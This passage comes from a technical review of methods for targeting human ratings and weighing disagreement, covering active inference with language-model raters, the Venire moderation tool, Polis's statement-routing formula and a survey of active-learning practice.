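To address this, they blend targeted and uniform sampling, usually by taking a weighted geometric mean of the two probabilities. If a text has a 0.1% chance of being sampled under targeting and a 10% chance under uniform sampling, the halfway blend gives it a 1% chance before rescaling to fit the budget, so its weight is a tenth of what it would be under targeting. They use an initial set of labels to measure how well the developer can predict the model's errors, then pick the blend that would do best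 if those predictions were wrong by up to a set amount. The blend stayed close to uniform when there were few initial labels and moved towards targeting as the predictions improved.

In Li and colleagues' replays, this method was essentially never worse than uniform or fully targeted sampling. The mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples, and they warn that the method is sensitive to how much prediction error the developer allows for.

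When Zrnic and Candès update the model during collection, they go through the items in a fixed order and can't return to one they have skipped. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new item from all those that remain. Across eight datasets, this was more efficient than the fixed order in the vast majority of settings, but it was sometimes better and sometimes worse than simpler methods such as uniform sampling.

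### Targeting groups of raters

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, by Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, adapts active inference to estimate a separate average for each demographic group. Its method, Perspective-Driven Inference, samples pairs of a text and a rater, and is more likely to choose a pair if the language model tends to mispredict ratings from people like that rater.

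The replays used two sets of 1,000 stored ratings, one of how polite emails were and one of how offensive Reddit comments were. In each of 20 trials, the method could reveal 200 of the 1,000, and the aim was to recover each group's average over the full set. A trial had five steps:

1. GPT-5.2 rated every text.
2. The researchers revealed 100 human ratings chosen uniformly at random.
3. They trained a predictor of GPT-5.2's squared error using only the raters' demographic details, such as age, gender and education.
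4. They revealed the other 100 ratings in three batches, with probabilities proportional to the predicted squared error, and retrained the predictor after each batch.
5. They corrected GPT-5.2's average for each group with that group's human ratings, weighted by the inverse of their probabilities.

Within each batch, 10% of the sampling probability was spread evenly over all pairs, so each pair kept at least a tenth of its chance under uniform sampling. This is a weaker safeguard than the default in Zrnic and Candès, which gives the uniform distribution half the weight.

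Perspective-Driven Inference also favors raters with high model error more strongly than the best rule for an overall average does. If the model's squared error is four times as high for one kind of rater as for another, the best rule makes raters of the first kind twice as likely to be chosen, while Perspective-Driven Inference makes them four times as likely, before smoothing.

### A gain for older raters and losses for younger ones

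The table compares targeting with prediction-powered inference, which chose all 200 ratings uniformly. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over the 20 trials.

| Task and age group | Ratings, uniform | Ratings, targeted | Error, uniform | Error, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, 18–34 | 106.8 | 105.0 | 2.93 | 5.51 |
| Politeness, 35–49 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 2.49 | 4.58 |
| Politeness, 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.63 | 11.23 |
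| Politeness, average of the groups | | | 6.35 | 7.10 |
| Offensiveness, 18–34 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 2.38 | 7.31 |
| Offensiveness, 35–49 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 3.57 | 5.57 |
| Offensiveness, 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Offensiveness, average of the groups | | | 3.86 | 6.04 |

GPT-5.2's predictions were least accurate for the oldest raters, and targeting lowered the error for that group on both tasks. It raised the error for both younger groups, and the average error over the three groups also rose. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this and present the method as a way to improve estimates for poorly modelled groups, not as a better method overall.

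The losses are better established than the gains. If the estimates are unbiased and roughly normal, an average error over 20 trials has a standard error of about 17% of its value. The improvements for older raters were 2.4 points on politeness and 0.4 points on offensiveness, with standard errors of about 3 and 1.3 points. Either improvement could be due to chance, although a third more ratings should lower the error by about as much as it fell on politeness. The increase from 2.38 to 7.31 for the youngest raters is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

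The fixed budget explains only a little of the increase in error. Extra ratings for older people mean fewer for other groups, but the younger groups lost only one or two ratings each. A developer would have to remove roughly three quarters of a group's ratings to double its error.

Uneven weights within the younger groups are a more likely cause. The predictor is trained on only 100 ratings at first, so it could easily overestimate by chance how hard some people, such as young men with a college degree, are to predict. If half of a group is four times as likely to be chosen as the other half, even though both are equally hard to predict, 100 ratings give an average only about as precise as 64 equally weighted ratings would. Mehrotra and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that the weights add variance when the model's error doesn't really differ between groups.

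Squared error is also an imperfect guide to where human ratings help. Suppose GPT-5.2 rates every comment exactly one point too low for one group. A few human ratings would reveal this and correct the average. Suppose that for another group its ratings are one point too high half the time and one point too low the other half. It would take many more human ratings for those errors to average out. The squared error is 1 in both cases, so the predictor treats them alike.

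Mehrotra and colleagues raise a related problem. Their predictor can't separate errors caused by a group being poorly represented from errors caused by lasting differences among its members. It will therefore also send ratings to groups that already have plenty, if their members disagree. More ratings make a divided group's average more precise, but they don't make its members easier to predict, so the predicted error stays high and the group keeps receiving ratings.

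Even so, either way of using human ratings gave much better estimates of offensiveness than GPT-5.2 alone. Without human corrections, the model's average error was between 14 and 20 points depending on the prompt, and between 24 and 28 points for raters aged 50 and over. Asking it to answer as a person of the rater's age, gender and education didn't fix this, and gave the largest error of any prompt for the oldest group.

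The paper doesn't test a quota, but one might have improved the estimate for older raters more than predicting errors did. The politeness data contain only about 46 ratings from people aged 50 and over. Revealing all 46 would have given that group's exact average in the replay and left 154 ratings for everyone else, so the errors for the two younger groups should have risen by only about 15%. In a live study, the 46 would be a sample of older people, so some error would remain, but five times as many ratings should cut it by more than half.

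### When the method is likely to help

Mehrotra and colleagues also ran tests on synthetic data, with 9,000 items from a large group and 1,000 from a small one, varying one condition at a time. Targeting differed most from uniform sampling, and helped the small group most, when that group made up less than 10% of the data and the model's error rate was over 20 percentage points higher for it than for the large group. The length of the uniform first phase mattered little as long as that phase used less than half of the budget. Uniform sampling was slightly better for the large group throughout.

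The paper's advice about the rating budget is inconsistent, so a developer can't get a clear minimum budget from it. According to the main text, targeting has an advantage when people rate at least 20% of the items, because the predictor needs enough ratings to learn from. But according to the appendix, the gain in precision is largest when the budget is small.

Mehrotra and colleagues then looked for differences in model error in three more datasets, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. None of their 21 tests remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap was largest for ratings of sarcasm, where the model was wrong on 38% of Black raters' judgements and 23% to 30% of those by other ethnic groups. When they tried targeting on these ratings only, the error in the estimated average for Black raters fell from 8.67 to 8.21 points, but the average error over all ethnic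 groups rose from 8.59 to 9.51.

They recommend using the first phase to check whether the model's error differs between groups before deciding to target. This check requires no extra ratings, but it may be inconclusive for the groups that matter most. For example, a first phase of 100 politeness ratings includes only about five from people aged 50 and over.

### Who does the extra work

Mehrotra and colleagues point out that the groups a language model predicts worst are often already marginalised. Targeting gives these groups more of the rating work. In the sarcasm replay, the number of ratings from Black raters rose by 38%, from 22.9 to 31.7. Mehrotra and colleagues say that researchers should tell participants about this trade-off and reflect it in their pay. They also warn that collecting demographic details creates privacy risks, including that someone could identify a participant.

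If a developer running a live study can't recruit more people from a small group, the same few will have to rate more texts, some of them offensive.

Targeting also does not always increase the number of ratings from the smallest groups. On offensiveness, it reduced the average number of ratings by Black participants from 9.0 to 6.8, although they were already the group with the fewest ratings. A developer who needs a reliable average for every group should therefore set a minimum number of raters for each, regardless of the predictor's output.

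### Model error is not the same as disagreement

Perspective-Driven Inference chooses raters by the model's expected error for people like them, and predicts that error without using the text. It doesn't look for scenarios that divide people. In one of the additional datasets, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled tweets about Brexit. The two groups disagreed strongly, with one calling 21% of the sampled tweets hateful and the other only 5%. Yet the model's error rates for them were similar, at 15% and 17% with the best prompt, so the method had no basis for favouring either group.

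For a single scenario, the model's expected squared error is the variance of people's ratings plus the squared distance between the model's rating and their average. If half of a group rates a reply 1 and half rates it 5, a model that correctly predicts the average of 3 still has a squared error of 4. If everyone rates the reply 5 and the model predicts 3, the squared error is also 4. A developer who targets predicted disagreement would find the first scenario and miss the second, although both deserve human ratings when the aim is to correct the model's average.

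These results apply only partly to a scenario bank. The correction should work for any bank that a language model can rate cheaply, and if the model is accurate, even random sampling can then save many human ratings. The evidence for targeting is weaker, because its advantage over uniform sampling with the same model was often small and depended on predicting the model's errors well. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest adding features of the text to their error predictor, which would bring the method closer to choosing scenarios, but they haven't tested this. Their texts were single emails, comments and responses, whereas a scenario has several replies that a rater compares, so a developer would have to predict the model's error on each reply.

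## Disagreement routing in working systems

Replays can't show how people react when a system decides what they look at next. The evidence on that comes from a user study of a moderation tool, the operating records of a consultation platform and a survey of practitioners. None of them compares targeted with random selection in live use.

### Panels for disputed moderation cases

Volunteer moderators on Reddit usually decide alone whether to remove a comment. In two earlier studies, pairs of moderators who judged the same comments disagreed on 13% and 23% of them. Having several moderators review each case could catch these disagreements, but it would be too much work. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts which cases would divide a team and recommends that several moderators vote on those.

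Venire uses BERT, a small language model, to predict each moderator's decision on a new comment. The input is the comment preceded by a code for the moderator, so the model can learn how that person tends to decide. The disagreement score is the chance that two randomly chosen predictions differ. If 70% of the predictions are to remove the comment, the score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Venire predicts each moderator's decision separately because a moderation log usually contains only one decision per case, which leaves no disagreements to train on directly.

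Koshy and colleagues first tested the predictor on 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each. They reduced each rating to toxic or not toxic, and called a comment low-consensus if its raters split three to two, as they did on 30% of comments. The predictor classified 70% of comments correctly without information about who the raters were and 73% with it. This is little or no better than calling every comment high-consensus, which would be right about 70% of the time. The predictor was more useful for ranking comments. It gave a random low-consensus comment a higher score than a random high-consensus one 69% of the time without rater information and 74% with it.

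The second test was closer to real moderation. Koshy and colleagues paid 34 Reddit users to apply a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a community where people invite others to try to change their opinions. The predictor learned from 3,280 comments with one judgement each. On 200 test comments with ten judgements each, it was right about consensus only 62% of the time.

Participants were also right 62% of the time when they guessed whether at least five of six other people would agree about a test comment. They earned 10 cents for each correct guess. The precision and recall that Koshy and colleagues report imply that about 39% of the cases were low-consensus, so someone who always predicted consensus would have been right about 61% of the time. Participants flagged 40% of the low-consensus cases, and 52% of the cases they flagged were low-consensus. Moderators who know their colleagues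 might do better, but a developer who asked raters to flag controversial scenarios would probably miss many of them.

### Which cases benefit from a panel

Koshy and colleagues then simulated panels with the stored judgements. One rater's judgement served as the first decision. In cases that went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers measured consistency by how often the final decision matched the majority of all the raters.

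The best rule sent cases to a panel when the first decision differed most from the predicted majority. On the toxicity data, it was nearly as consistent as universal panels while sending just over 30% of cases to a panel. That takes roughly 1,300 to 1,600 reviews per 1,000 cases, while universal panels need at least 2,000, plus a third review for every tie. On the r/ChangeMyView comments, about 60% of cases had to go to a panel, which takes 1,600 to 2,200 reviews per 1,000 cases.

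Ranking cases by the disagreement score alone uncovered more disagreements than random choice did, but didn't seem to make decisions more consistent. This is because a panel helps less on the most divided cases than on cases with one dissenter. When five raters split four to one, a single reviewer matches the majority 80% of the time, and a panel of three always does because it can contain only one dissenter. When they split three to two, a panel raises the figure only from 60% to 70%. A developer who wants to record the division instead of settling it would have more reason to direct reviews to the three-to-two cases.

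### What moderators said

Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight moderators before they built Venire. Six moderators, five of whom had been interviewed, then each tried it for about 20 minutes on real comments from r/ChangeMyView, pretending to be new to the team. No community used it for actual decisions.

All six moderators opened panels when they were unsure. Five considered a panel when the model's prediction contradicted their decision, but only two did so because the model predicted a split. Four took a prediction that matched their decision as a reason not to open one. This saves work, but a dispute that the model fails to predict could stay hidden. The moderators generally said the predictions didn't change their decisions to remove or approve comments. Koshy and colleagues caution that this is self-reported, and that people can be biased without realising it.

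In the first interviews, six of the eight participants thought the model could reveal disagreements that teams were missing. Five thought disagreements were fairly rare in their own communities, although one pointed out that moderators seldom hear about each other's decisions. Five worried about workload, and four thought the feature might go unused. One said a ruling that takes three days hardly matters because the post is no longer active by then.

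### How Polis chooses the next statement

Polis is an open-source website for public consultations. Participants write short statements about a question and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, one at a time. Few people vote on everything, so the software draws each person's next statement at random, with probabilities proportional to a priority score. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula as

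priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²,

where N is the number of votes so far. P(agree) is the number of agree votes plus 1, divided by N + 2, and P(pass) works the same way for passes. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map of opinion, and E is the distance from its centre to an imaginary person who has only agreed with this statement. The table works through a statement with 12 agree votes, 4 disagree votes, 4 passes and an E of 1.

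| Part of the formula | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| P(agree) | 13/22 = 0.59 | Favours statements that people support |
| 1 − P(pass) | 17/22 = 0.77 | Holds back statements that people skip, which may be unclear |
| 1 + E | 2 | Favours statements that help place people on the map |
| 1 + 2^(3 − N/5) | 1.5 | Gives new statements a chance; starts at 9 and falls towards 1 |

The product is 1.37, and squaring it gives a priority of 1.88. A new statement with no votes and an E of 0 has a priority of (0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 9)² = 5.06, so it is 2.7 times as likely to appear next.

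The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* explains that Polis shows divisive statements more often because they help to identify opinion groups. But the formula also favors statements with more agree votes. If the example had 4 agree votes and 12 disagree votes, with the same E, its priority would be 0.28, about a seventh as high, although people would be just as divided. Gelauff (2026) calculates in *It Takes Three to Converse* that after 30 votes, a statement everyone accepts has 961 times the priority of one everyone rejects, if E is the same. A convener (the person or body running the consultation) can also learn what participants think from a statement everyone rejects, but Polis would rarely show such a statement again.

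Early passes can also make a statement unlikely to be shown. If the first three people pass and E stays at 0, the priority falls to about an eightieth of its starting value. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a debate about whether people pass on experts' statements because of the technical language.

Polis gave every statement the same priority until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug, according to Gelauff, who examined the source code and the records of 119 conversations. Polis's best-known consultation, about regulating Uber in Taiwan, took place before routing existed, so its success is not evidence about routing. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment, which would require identifying the conversations it affected.

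### What missing votes do to the results

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) report in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that participants in the Uber consultation voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 comments, or about 5%. Gelauff found that the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements in conversations that kept adding new ones, and on 93% in conversations with a short, nearly fixed list. Across all the conversations, doubling the number of statements was associated with only about 14% more votes per person, so participants voted on a smaller share of longer lists.

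A statement has the same priority for every participant, so routing alone doesn't send it mainly to its supporters. But a low-priority statement is more likely to reach people who vote for a long time, and a statement submitted late misses everyone who has already left. If the people who see a statement hold different views from those who don't, its percentages will be biased. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements collect a disproportionate share of the votes.

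Uneven numbers of votes also affect which statements Polis lists as common ground. For each opinion group, Polis estimates the share who agree by adding 1 to the agree votes and 2 to the total, then multiplies the groups' shares. Suppose there are two groups, and 90% of the voters in each agree with two statements. The first statement has ten votes from each group and scores 0.69, while the second has 200 from each and scores 0.80. The second ranks higher only because more people voted on it, and the priority formula sends more voters to statements that are already popular.

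To draw the map, Polis fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. This pulls people who voted on few statements towards the centre, so the software moves them back out. This correction doubles the distance from the centre for someone who voted on a quarter of the statements. Small and colleagues admit that routing undermines the correction, because the statements people see first tend to be those that separate them most. The correction can then push people too far out.

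The number of opinion groups is also uncertain. Polis regroups participants as votes arrive, starting from its previous result, and always divides them into two to five groups. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33, and was lower in 9. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more accurate, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing votes. But a convener who announces that the public has two camps may be reporting a product of the software, which makes at least two groups even when everyone agrees.

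Choosing statements adaptively can also make a summary fairer. Halpern and colleagues point out that a list of the most popular statements can ignore 49% of participants if the other 51% agree among themselves. Their minimum standard for a list of five statements, for example, is that whenever a fifth of the participants all agree with some statement, at least one of those participants should agree with a statement on the list. To check this, a convener needs to know which statements the same people support. If 2,000 people each voted on ten or eleven of the 197 Uber comments at random, only about five would have voted on both comments in any given pair.

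Halpern and colleagues prove that choosing in advance which statements each person sees can require an impractical number of voters. Their alternative shows each new voter the current list alongside other statements, and replaces a listed statement with another if the change would represent enough people whom the list leaves out. The number of voters their guarantee requires grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but with the sixth power of the list's length. In tests on data from Polis and Reddit, a version that reuses votes produced representative lists from far fewer votes. Their rule chooses statements to represent people the list has missed, rather than to target disagreement.

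### What practitioners report

Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. 63 of them had used active learning, 48 with human annotators. The true share of users is probably lower, because the researchers had personally invited people who had published on the subject. Excluding the 33 respondents who came through those invitations, 36 of 111 had used it.

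For 55 of the 63 users, one motive was to get labelled data as cheaply as possible, but the survey didn't measure how much they saved. The 48 respondents answered questions about their most recent project, and 33 of those projects had started in 2020 or later. Respondents rated active learning effective or very effective in 22 of the 33. The 23 who didn't choose "very effective" then saw a list of possible reasons. Three said active learning hadn't reduced their costs, and five said it had created a sampling bias in their corpus. Across all 48 projects, 36 respondents saw the list, of whom four gave the first reason and six gave the second.

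These figures probably understate the bias. Respondents who called the method very effective never saw the question, and a team without a random sample for comparison may not notice that its corpus is unrepresentative. Among 57 people who had used other methods but not active learning, 10 said they had wanted to avoid sampling bias and 14 weren't convinced that active learning would cut costs.

These projects most often used active learning to choose items the model was uncertain about, and most didn't look for disagreement between people. When annotators disagreed, 14 of the 48 projects picked one of the labels and six deleted the item. Another 15 had at most one annotation per item, so they couldn't observe disagreement. The survey therefore shows that practitioners find targeting useful for training models, but it provides little evidence about whether targeting would help them describe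 people's values.

### Deciding cases and describing a public

A moderation team can judge Venire by whether the team's decisions improve. The panel cases don't have to be typical for this, because each panel decides only its own case. But the panel records would be misleading as a measure of how often the team's moderators disagree overall. Suppose 300 of 1,000 cases go to panels and the first two moderators disagree on half of them, while they would have disagreed on 10% of the other 700. The disagreement rate in the panel records would be 50%, but the rate across all 1,000 cases would be 22%.

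Polis conveners usually want to describe a public. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. That figure depends on who wrote the statements, which ones the moderators admitted and which ones the software kept showing, so it isn't necessarily a sign of broad consensus, though a convener could easily read it as one. Gelauff can't tell how much routing contributes. Inverse probability weighting could correct for the routing, but it requires each statement's chance of being shown, which the Polis data files don't include. Gelauff recommends that platforms record it.

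Gelauff notes that researchers used Polis with a representative sample of about 1,000 US adults to draft principles for a language model. Even with such a sample, the Polis statements may not resemble the questions the model will face. This matters less if the developer only wants candidate principles, because a later survey can ask everyone about the most promising ones.

A system that targets difficult cases can also collect the ratings needed for an unbiased average across all cases. In the moderation example, the team could also send a random 70 of the 700 ordinary cases to panels. With these 70 to 140 extra reviews, the team could estimate the overall disagreement rate to within about 5 percentage points.
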